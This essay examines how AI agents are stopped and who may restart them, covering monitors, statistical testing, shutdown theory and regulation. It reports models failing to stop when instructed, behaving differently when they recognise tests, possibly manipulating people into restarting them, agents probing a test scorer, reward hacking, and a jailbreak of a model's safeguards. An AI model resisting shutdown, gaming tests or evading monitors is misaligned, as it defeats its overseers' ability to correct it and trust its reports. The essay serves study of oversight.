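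After the AI is switched off, operators have to run the column themselves, and those who have relied on an optimiser for years may have had little practice at choosing targets. A plant can set a goal, such as stabilising the column within 30 minutes of switching off the AI, and test it in regular drills. When the AI is switched back on, it can first run in an advisory mode, displaying its targets while the operators keep control and compare them with their own.

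## What an opaque model hides from the trip and the reset

The trip on the distillation column works because engineers know three things about the column. They can measure the pressure that makes it dangerous. They know the column is safe with its heating off. After a trip, they can find the fault, repair it and check the repair before anyone presses reset. A host program can keep an agent stopped without any knowledge of the model, but people need the same three kinds of knowledge to decide when to stop the agent and when to release it.

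### A demand without a gauge

Some hazards from an agent are as easy to measure as pressure. A host program can add up the last hour's refunds, count deleted files or detect a connection to a forbidden address, and trip at a fixed limit. A limit of £2,000 an hour would have stopped the refund agent before anyone understood why it was overpaying.

Other hazards have no quantity to measure. If an agent writes software with a security hole, the software may still run normally and pass its tests. The usual substitute for a gauge is a *monitor*, a program or second model that reads the agent's work and can trip the agent if it judges the work dangerous. A monitor can miss a hazardous run or trip a harmless one.

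In this invented example, a company runs an agent 10,000 times a day, and 1 run in 1,000 is hazardous. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the hazardous runs and wrongly trips on 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Hazardous runs | Harmless runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitor trips the agent** | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| **Monitor does nothing** | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| **Total** | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

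The monitor is correct on about 99 per cent of runs, but only about one trip in twelve is real. If properly investigating a trip takes 20 minutes, 109 trips take 36 hours, which is a day's work for five people. One person on an eight-hour shift has less than four and a half minutes for each. Someone who resets every trip without looking will be right 92 per cent of the time, and may not hear about the other 8 per cent until much later. The Therac-25's operators were in a similar position, because on some days they saw dozens of apparently harmless pauses that they could clear with a key.

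Let *p* be the share of runs that are hazardous, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it trips. The share of trips that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising *s* from 90 to 99 per cent barely helps the person at the reset button, because the share of trips that are real rises only from 8 to 9 per cent. Cutting *f* from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises that share to 47 per cent and leaves 19 trips a day. A second monitor could check every run that the first one trips. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, about nine trips a day would remain, eight of them real, but the pair would miss nearly two hazardous runs a day instead of one. The mistakes may not be independent, however, because two language models that read the same text may both be misled by the same sentence, just as one faulty pressure sensor can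 disable both a controller and a trip.

What the monitor looks for also matters. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that seven models released in 2026 usually stopped when an authorised request told them to, but none did so every time. On two sets of standard software tasks, only 17 and 29 per cent of the failures to stop included an explicit refusal or postponement. Mostly the model issued its next command. A monitor that searched for refusals would therefore have missed most of these failures, even if it recognised every refusal. On tasks from recorded conversations with software developers, it could have caught about 70 per cent. In this case a gauge does exist, because a host program can detect any command that arrives after a stop request, whatever text accompanies it.

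A company can measure *f* by reviewing the trips, but its records don't show which runs the monitor missed. To estimate *s*, staff have to give the monitor runs they already know to be hazardous. This is a proof test, and it covers only the kinds of hazard that somebody thought of.

### Whether it is safe to stop

The EU's AI Act requires a stop that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". As Perez points out, rules on stopping rarely specify what counts as a safe state. An agent that only drafts text can stop safely by refusing all further requests. For an agent moving a hospital's appointments to a new database, whether a stop is safe depends on when it happens, because the agent may have deleted some appointments from the old database and not yet written them to the new one.

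The humanoid robot described earlier has the same difficulty, and researchers have measured how well a monitor can deal with it. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* defines the safe-stoppability of a state *x* as

*V*(*x*) is the probability that the stopping program, starting in *x*, brings the robot to a stable standing posture within a time limit, without a fall or a forbidden collision.

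The robot counts as stoppable while *V*(*x*) is at or above a chosen threshold. *V* depends on both the robot's posture and the stopping program, so a better program makes more states stoppable.

The researchers used a simulator to estimate *V* because they could not make a real robot fall hundreds of times. They recorded 40 runs in which a humanoid picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and put it down. They then copied moments from these recordings into the simulator, ran the stopping program from each one, and labelled it by whether the simulated robot reached its standing posture safely. A neural network learned to predict the labels. The researchers took extra samples around the moments it got wrong, since most moments of ordinary walking are easy and it would learn little from them. The riskiest moments were picking up and putting down the object, when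 the legs were still but an arm could hit something on its way to the stopping posture.

The threshold determines how readily the monitor stops the robot. In simulation, three settings gave these results:

| Setting | Unsafe moments recognised | Safe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Middle | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Permissive | 81.5% | 98.9% |

On five new recordings from the real robot, again with simulated stops, the monitor correctly classified 94.1 per cent of unsafe moments and 70.0 per cent of safe ones. It would have signalled a stop needlessly at three in ten safe moments. The researchers accept this because a false alarm is far less serious than a broken robot. But in a factory, frequent false alarms would give staff a reason to switch the monitor off.

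The paper also argues that recognising over 99 per cent of unsafe moments meets the risk reduction required for the second of the four safety integrity levels. A system at that level fails on between one in a thousand and one in a hundred demands, and the cautious setting falls in this range only in simulation. The 5.9 per cent of unsafe moments that the monitor missed on the real recordings would correspond to the lowest level. When the researchers gave the simulated floor more grip, recognition of unsafe moments dropped from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent, too low for any level. None of these percentages is a failure rate per demand, because each is a share of labelled moments from one task.

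One advantage of software agents is that a company can copy the agent's whole working environment, stop the copy after every step and check whether its records still match. For the refund agent, this would reveal the gap between the bank's payment and the entry in the database. The programmer could then write an ordinary rule, without a learned prediction, that lets the agent finish both steps before it stops. The copy can't include the bank or the customers, so it shows only what a stop does to the company's own records.

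### The same weights after a restart

After the fired heater trips, an engineer replaces the faulty regulator and watches a gauge between the regulator and the closed fuel valves. If the new regulator leaked, the pressure there would rise. The gauge at the burners wouldn't reveal a leak, because the pressure there is low whenever the valves are closed. The engineer knows how a working regulator behaves and has a reading that would be different if the repair had failed.

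Restarting a model does not change its *weights*, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds to text. If the host program also restores the model's *context*, the conversation and documents it was working from, the model receives the same text and may make the same request. Clearing the context removes one possible trigger, but the next customer's email may contain it. Host programs also usually choose a model's words partly at random, so a fault may not reappear even with identical text. If a fault appears in one run in twenty, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will not appear in a single rerun.

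The weights, the input and the random choices together determine the model's output, so by the definition used earlier for displays, its behaviour is visible to anyone who has all three. A table matching each reading to its behaviour exists in principle, but it would need a row for every possible text, and the only general way to fill in a row is to run the model.

Sometimes the cause lies outside the model, as with the courier's new wording, and staff can correct the instructions. Suppose instead that the agent pays anyone who threatens to post a bad review. The cause is then somewhere in the weights, and an instruction to ignore threats may not fix it. The company can leave the model as it is and have the host program block any refund unless the courier has recorded the parcel as lost. Staff can test that interlock with a few requests, much as they would test a limit switch. The person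 who presses reset is then vouching for the interlock, which staff can check, and not for the model. An interlock protects customers only from faults that somebody has foreseen, and some useful work can't be restricted so tightly.

### What 300 clean runs prove

If nobody can inspect the model, staff can try it many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that still has a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean record. For small *p*, the answer is close to

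*p* = 3 / *n*.

By the *rule of three*, if 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

An upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate is weak for a busy agent, because it allows 100 failures a day at 10,000 daily runs. Staff need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support 1 in 10,000. A single failure among the 300 trials raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

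The confidence level also applies only to a single batch of trials planned in advance. If staff reword the instructions after each failed batch and try again, a model that still fails 1 per cent of the time has a 22 per cent chance of passing at least one of five batches. Anyone in a hurry to restart an agent will be tempted to do this.

The trials also have to be independent and typical of real use. Three hundred rewordings of one email amount to little more than one trial. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, how often a model failed to stop varied with the kind of task, so trials without a failure on one kind of task are weak evidence that the model will stop on another.

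The calculation also breaks down if the model responds differently when a test looks like a test. Let *h* be the failure rate in real use and *r* the share of trials that the model recognises as tests, and suppose that it never fails in those. The failure rate during testing is then (1 − *r*) × *h*, and 300 clean trials show only that

*h* < 0.01 / (1 − *r*).

If the model recognises nine tests in ten, the limit rises from 1 to 10 per cent. If it recognises all of them, there is no limit, and more trials won't help. Standard benchmark tasks are especially doubtful because they may have been in the model's training data. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise tests drawn from real conversations with developers. Using such tests should reduce *r*, the share of tests the model recognises, but nobody can calculate the limit without a value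 of *r* for the model itself.

The company could count the agent's first 300 runs after a restart as trials, since real use avoids the problem of the model recognising a test. It might cap each payment at £20 and have a person approve it. The agent would then handle real emails, and any failure would show up before money left the bank. But if the model responds differently to small sums, these runs won't show what it does with large ones.

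### Reasoning traces and activations

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before they act. The trace can greatly shorten the search for a cause. In one test by Biyani and colleagues, a model ordered to stop because its budget was nearly spent replied that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Staff who read this can see that the order worked as a deadline, then reword the order and test it again.

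Such explanations are often missing. On one set of benchmark tasks, 52 per cent of the failures to stop came with no stated justification, compared with 24 per cent on the other set and 9 per cent in the developers' conversations. Biyani and colleagues also warn that a stated reason doesn't prove what the underlying reason was.

Traces are more useful when investigators can compare them with what the agents did. In July 2026, the first account of the attack on Hugging Face described a single system that had strayed while pursuing the goal of its test. As Perez recounts, reports published five weeks later replaced that account. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, had examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer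 worked. Someone deciding on a reset in July might have looked for a fault in one agent and missed the channel between agents.

*Interpretability* research tries to relate a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, to things that people understand. One common tool is a *probe*, a small program that learns from human-labelled examples to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as one that occurs when the model is writing something false. A probe used to trip an agent is another monitor, with its own misses and false trips. Its main attraction is that it doesn't read the agent's text, so its mistakes may differ from those of a monitor that does. In the invented example, a second monitor would need to make different mistakes from the first to clear away most of the false trips.

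Researchers can also change activations. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) investigates whether this can shift a small model's answers towards accepting a shutdown while leaving its other answers alone. The paper cautions that a model's choice to keep running doesn't demonstrate an aim of self-preservation. The distinction matters for a reset because a misread instruction and an aim to stay on would need different repairs. A company that rents access to a model over the internet usually can't see the activations and may receive only a summary of the reasoning.

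### Systems with a stake in being stopped

Unlike a relief valve, a system that pursues a goal may have a reason to prevent people from stopping it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch.

A latch beyond the agent's reach limits what it can do about the stop. The agent can influence the reset more easily, because people decide whether to reset it partly from what it has written and how it behaves in tests. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) raises the possibility that an advanced AI could design the work it leaves behind to trick people into switching it back on with fewer restrictions. Theorists have therefore looked for agents that have no reason to interfere.

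#### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. In one example, a warehouse robot earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. Suppose a fetched box earns 1 point, a sorted box earns 0.6, and both take equally long. Because rain cuts half the trips short, fetching earns only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. An agent could learn to disable its stop button in the same way.

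An agent is *safely interruptible* if it still ends up learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Whether it does depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Let *r* now be the reward for a step, γ a discount on later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*) the estimated value of taking action *a* in the next situation *s*′. Two standard methods aim for these values:

Q-learning: *r* + γ × the largest *Q*(*s*′, *a*) over all available actions *a*

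Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*) for the action *a* that the agent actually takes next.

When somebody forces the robot to stop, Sarsa updates its estimate using the forced action and learns that going outside is worth less. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, so the interruption doesn't lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa is too if it uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

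They assume that the reward correctly describes the task and, for these two methods, that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. The agent must also be able to explore, so the button can't always work early in its learning. For an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment, they let a pressed button take effect at step *t* with probability 1 − 1 / log(*t* + 1). After a million steps, the probability is still only 93 per cent. The button gets another chance to take effect at the next step, but no one would approve an emergency stop that unreliable.

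Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models. Scheduled stops may need a different solution, because an agent that behaves as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to put its work in order beforehand. Even if an agent is safely interruptible and hasn't learned to avoid stops, whatever led someone to press the button may remain after the reset.

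#### The shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, seeks an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often interfere with the button.

Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 4, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the button if the agent does nothing. Its expected value is 7. If it can reduce that chance to 10 per cent, its expected value rises to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4, so it has a reason to interfere. If the two values were reversed, it would gain by getting somebody to press the button. It has no reason to interfere only if it has no preference between the two outcomes. Another version of the paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, adds that the more patient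 an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out six assumptions behind Thornley's first theorem. Five concern consistent choice. The agent's preferences aren't circular and don't depend on what else is on offer. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and doesn't mind if probability shifts between results it likes equally. It also plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards. The sixth assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button.

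Thorstad accepts the five for the sake of argument but objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. A request is evidence that carrying on may do harm, and an agent that takes this into account may prefer to shut down. If it also cares about what people want, it is no longer indifferent to tampering after a request. He compares such an agent to a dog that would like to eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to. He is also cautious about the evidence from the experiments with 13 models mentioned earlier, the most capable of which date from 2025, because nothing seriously harmful was at stake and clearer instructions removed the resistance in three leading models.

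Thorstad is mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, and he is right that the theorem doesn't show that real models will resist a clear request. But his reply works only for agents that already respond to human wishes. After an incident, the person at the reset button has a new reason to doubt that the model does, and can't find out by inspecting it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result about five criteria for a *corrigible* agent, one that lets people correct it. No single reward function can meet all five in every environment of a certain class, where the agent has an off switch and can tamper with its own reward. An agent may still behave well in a particular setting.

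Thornley also proposes a remedy in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), which is to train agents to prefer one course of events to another only when both last equally long. Such an agent would prefer five coins to two in a game of ten moves, but it would have no preference between a short game and a long one, and so no reason to keep itself running. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents in small grid worlds to behave almost exactly this way.

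Thorstad objects that this training makes agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game, or press a button to play a longer game and collect 9. An ordinary agent always chooses the longer game. An agent trained by this method chooses each game half the time and averages 5 coins, and the loss grows with the number of coins in the longer game. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how dangerous agents are. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, a follow-up on the proposal, describes today's agents as too weak to present an immediate threat by resisting shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can already do damage without intending to resist shutdown.

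#### A safety valve

Conitzer drops one of Thornley's conditions and makes shutdown the AI's main goal. Its secondary goal is to be useful when it can't shut itself down. The AI runs in a weak sandbox inside a strong one, with the shutdown button between them. Like a disc designed to burst before a boiler does, the inner sandbox should fail first, so that an AI with any ability that would be dangerous outside can break out and reach the button. For instance, a single visit to a certain public website could shut the AI down. An AI that gained free access to the internet would then visit that site before doing anything else.

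Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous AI under this scheme. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level at which four things hold:

1. An AI at that level or above can break out of the inner sandbox.
2. People will try out an AI at least that able, but still below the dangerous level, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
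3. That AI will break out at once and press the button.
4. People will then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. Designers would have to foresee every dangerous ability, and abilities would have to grow without large jumps. The AI would also have to pursue the goal people gave it. But a written goal is only one influence on a language model's output, and training the model to complete every task could make it put off its own shutdown until the work was done. Even a working valve could do harm if it opens late, because switching the AI off may no longer be safe if people have depended on it for years before it finds a way out.

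The fourth assumption is about people. Conitzer asks whether they would switch the AI back on with a stronger inner sandbox, and warns that the failsafe would be pointless if they did so without first studying what had happened. Train drivers have done much the same, resetting the brakes and driving on just after passing a red signal.

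## Who may release a stopped AI system

The risk that people restart a stopped AI system too soon depends partly on who has the authority to restart it. That person does not have to be the one who stopped it.

Anyone in a bakery who sees a danger may press the mixer's emergency stop, even a customer. But nobody would ask a customer to reset the mixer, because the person who resets it has to know that the danger has gone, and that takes some knowledge of the machine and of who is working on it.

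### Many may stop, few may restart

Suppose five people work near a machine, and each has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a fault. If any of them may stop it, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

Now suppose the machine has stopped but is still faulty, and each person has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing it safe. If any of them may restart it, the chance of a dangerous restart is

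1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

If two named people must both agree, and each has a 0.1 chance of agreeing by mistake, the chance of a mistaken release is 0.1² = 0.01. Lockout is stricter and requires everyone's consent. This calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, which they won't if they all rely on the same wrong report.

Letting everybody stop a system also leads to misuse and delay. Perez cites a British train operator that counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Some stops are themselves dangerous, so industries restrict who may order them. On a modern train between stations, the passenger alarm alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. American federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of a chemical process to "qualified operators". After a refinery fire in 2012, California let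 any refinery employee recommend a shutdown but allowed only the operator in charge of the unit to order one.

People can also release a stopped machine without meaning to. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil stood overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

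A technician who restores a server from a backup could bring back an agent's old keys. Restricting who can use the reset button is therefore not enough if other routine work can undo the stop.

### What AI rules provide

Perez's survey covers forty instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. He counts a stopping requirement as binding if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires systems to be built so that they can be halted. The seven instruments that qualify are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU's act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running system. The other four restrict a service or its use, for example by suspending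 the service or revoking a customer's licence.

The figure would be seven of 28, rather than seven of forty, if one counted the thirteen similar American state laws on companion chatbots as a single entry. Perez also says his list is probably not exhaustive. But the count doesn't affect his finding about restarts, because he found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.

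The older Korean act comes closest to the wide authority to stop that exists in a plant. The head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. If one agency demanded the shutdown and another thought the danger had passed, the act provides no rule for deciding which view prevails. In Vietnam, the authorities may require a "temporary" suspension, but the law doesn't specify who may end it.

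The PAUSE Act, a Californian bill that failed to become law, would have required something like a latch with a manual reset. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the case and decided what to do. The moderator could have been an employee of the chatbot's operator.

### Who stops AI systems in practice

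Perez's incident study shows who has stopped AI systems so far. It uses the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of 1,480 incidents of reported harm or near harm. Perez used 80 incidents to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400. He resolved their disagreements by a fixed procedure, except for disputed cases involving agents or physical harm, which he decided himself. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

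Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of these cases, or 80 per cent. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. For example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol, and the mall took its robots out of service only days later. The table shows what stopped the other 241 systems. The last column is an inference from the kind of stop and is not part of the study.

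| What stopped the system | Incidents | Who would normally have to release it |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by a private organisation, such as the developer | 76 | The same organisation |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | The agency, or a court that overturns the order |
| A court order | 41 | The court, or a higher one |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | The provider |
| An automatic cut-off in the system | 32 | Whoever the designer chose |

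A private organisation can therefore lift the most common kind of stop by itself. Perez did not record whether or how the stopped systems returned to use, so the study can't show which kind of release works best.

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents. That sounds better than it is, because most answers were "nothing", and two coders who usually give the same answer will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

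κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is the share of cases in which the coders agreed and *c* is the share expected by chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63 per cent of incidents. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of them. Because he chose hard cases, the error rate for the whole set is probably lower.

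A larger problem for the 80 per cent figure is that the database collects things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include malfunctions that someone stopped before they caused harm. The share of all dangerous AI malfunctions that nobody stops may therefore be well below 80 per cent.

Perez also examined 632 incidents in which a stop would have been possible but did not exist. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126, though this result depends on a coding rule that treated deepfakes and similar content as gaps in the law. For agents the pattern was reversed, with technology missing in 30 of 35 incidents. The right to stop an agent, or to keep it stopped, therefore achieves little unless the agent also has a stop that works.

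### The European stop button

Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the *provider*, the company that supplies such a system, will have to build in the stop button or similar procedure that Article 14(4)(e) requires. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, assigns the people who may operate it. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must also suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

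No public authority may press the stop button, but national authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled, and the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Perez finds no conditions in the act for resuming operation after a suspension. Suppose a hospital suspends a system that ranks emergency patients because it put several people with chest pain too far down the list. Three days later the provider sends an update and says the fault is gone. The hospital stopped the system on its own judgement and will probably restart it the same way, but it can't inspect the model and may not know how the provider tested the update. Perez proposes giving deployers access to the provider's documented testing procedures, which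 providers must already compile for the authorities. The hospital could then at least check whether the tests included patients with chest pain.

### The proposed American kill switch

A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give a public authority a power that the European act does not. The bill would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others, for example through a hosted service, and that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. It would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

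The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop the model from answering, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. In the draft of 13 July, the Secretary of Homeland Security only has to consider requiring a graduated set of milder measures, including reducing computing power, disabling individual capabilities, and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Some accounts of the bill make these measures sound compulsory. Anadolu Agency lists the first two among the abilities companies must maintain, and the sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), mentions throttling.

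The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The company's confirmation would not be enough, so the Secretary would then verify compliance by audit, operating data, inspection or other forensic review, much as an industrial control system uses feedback from the valve.

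Incidents during structured testing would not trigger the emergency power. According to Tom's Hardware, in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the attack on Hugging Face probably would not have triggered it because the attack began in an internal evaluation.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary had not answered after five days, the request would count as refused and the system would stay stopped, as it would with a latch that no one had reset. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

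But the draft does not provide for a reset, since it contains no expiry date, no conditions for lifting an order and no procedure for a company that has repaired the fault. An appeal is about whether the Secretary was right to issue the order. A company may accept that the order was right and still want to show, three weeks later, that the danger has gone, but by then the 48 hours have passed. The Secretary could presumably withdraw the order, but the draft does not specify the evidence needed or a deadline for deciding.

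Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and Congress had not enacted it by early October.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The United States has already stopped and released an AI model without such a law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Unlike Mythos 5, it had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

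According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify security weaknesses in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do the same, and that nobody had shown any harm.

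The company then trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. Perez writes that the government validated this fix. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Reset and restart were thus separate acts, the first by the government and the second by the company.

The evidence for releasing the model was narrower than the reason for stopping it. The new classifier showed that one known method no longer worked, but not that no similar method existed. Similarly, a test of the fired heater's new regulator shows only that this regulator holds. The repair hardly justified an 18-day suspension if Anthropic was right that the original method mattered little. If the government was right that it mattered a great deal, blocking it was weak evidence that the model's safeguards were now adequate.

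The government did not publish its directive or disclose a specific national-security finding, so outsiders could check little about the order. Much of what the public knew came from Anthropic, which was subject to it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

### Pauses that companies impose on themselves

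In other cases the developer both stopped the work and decided when it could continue. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety policy. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet strengthened security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools, while other development continued.

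OpenAI based this decision on its own preliminary evaluations. The pause applied to activities that lacked certain controls, so in principle an activity could resume once the controls were in place. This condition is easier to check than the model's safety, because an engineer can test whether an environment has a route to the internet. Outsiders could read the announcement but could not inspect the environments.

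Outsiders knew even less about two earlier interruptions at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company rolled back part of the training of Mythos Preview, another of its models, after finding *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers intended. In April it froze some of its training environments. It disclosed neither interruption until 31 August, so before then nobody outside the company could have asked why the work had stopped or what had justified resuming it.

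Companies may be more willing to stop an AI system if they can do so privately, since an announcement can alarm customers and investors. This is a reason to let them pause without publicity, but a weaker reason to let them resume without a record that outsiders can later examine, because by then they have already decided to stop.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned

Aviation has a much fuller procedure for release. On 13 March 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on preliminary evidence. It lifted the order in November 2020 and issued a directive listing the corrections every aircraft needed before it could fly again. The return to service required new software, new pilot training and a review by the FAA.

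The FAA made the return depend on removing the danger. It did not set a date in advance or require the accident investigation to finish first. An inspector could check each aircraft against the list. A company that releases an AI model can produce a similar list for its host program and classifiers, but not for the weights.

The FAA also had some stake in the outcome. It had certified the aircraft, and an agency that has approved a system may find it hard to admit that the approval was wrong. Perez counts the certification process among the design problems behind the crashes. The FAA was also the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground the plane, two days after China.

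### The developer or an outsider

The main argument for letting the developer release its own system is that the developer knows it best. The developer has the training records, the logs and the engineers, and can repair a fault quickly. Deployers can't inspect the model, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate one. An outsider who signs a release may just be repeating the developer's conclusion.

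The argument against it is that the developer loses money while the system is stopped. Suppose that resuming now, instead of after another month of checks, is worth £10 million, and that a remaining fault, which the checks would find, would cause £1 billion of harm. Resuming is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is below

£10 million / £1 billion = 1 per cent.

If the developer gains the whole £10 million but would pay for only a tenth of the harm, it can expect to profit from releasing the system as long as the chance of harm is below 10 per cent. A developer that weighs only its own costs can therefore release the system too early without being dishonest.

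An independent evaluator has the opposite incentive. The evaluator gains nothing from the £10 million and would share the blame for an accident, so the safest answer for the evaluator is always to ask for more tests. The delay harms other people. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", but the government issued a new one with the same effect. Perez cites an estimate of about 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

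Requiring both the developer and the evaluator to agree prevents the developer from releasing the system early, but gives the evaluator a veto. The veto is less of a problem if the evaluator must decide by a deadline and apply conditions written down when the system stopped. For the 1 per cent threshold, the condition might be 300 new trials without a failure, chosen and run by the evaluator. Those trials would have the weaknesses of any test of an opaque model, but the developer could not keep rewording the model's instructions until it happened to pass a batch.

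Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic has committed to this, and OpenAI has followed. Their access would answer much of the objection that outsiders don't know enough. But the arrangement is voluntary and rests on contracts, and it doesn't give evaluators the power to keep a system stopped. They could warn the public about a bad restart, though perhaps after it had happened.

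Access also matters because the developer's evidence may come partly from AI. Anthropic warns in its safety policy that future systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be able to obscure evidence, and it asks for very high standards of evidence in that case. Perez replies that a high standard is a poor defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence.

### When nobody decides

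Perez wants a new emergency power over the companies that supply computing and host models. An order would have to state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. It would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that the order was necessary. American air pollution law offers a precedent, since it limits the regulator's own emergency orders to sixty days.

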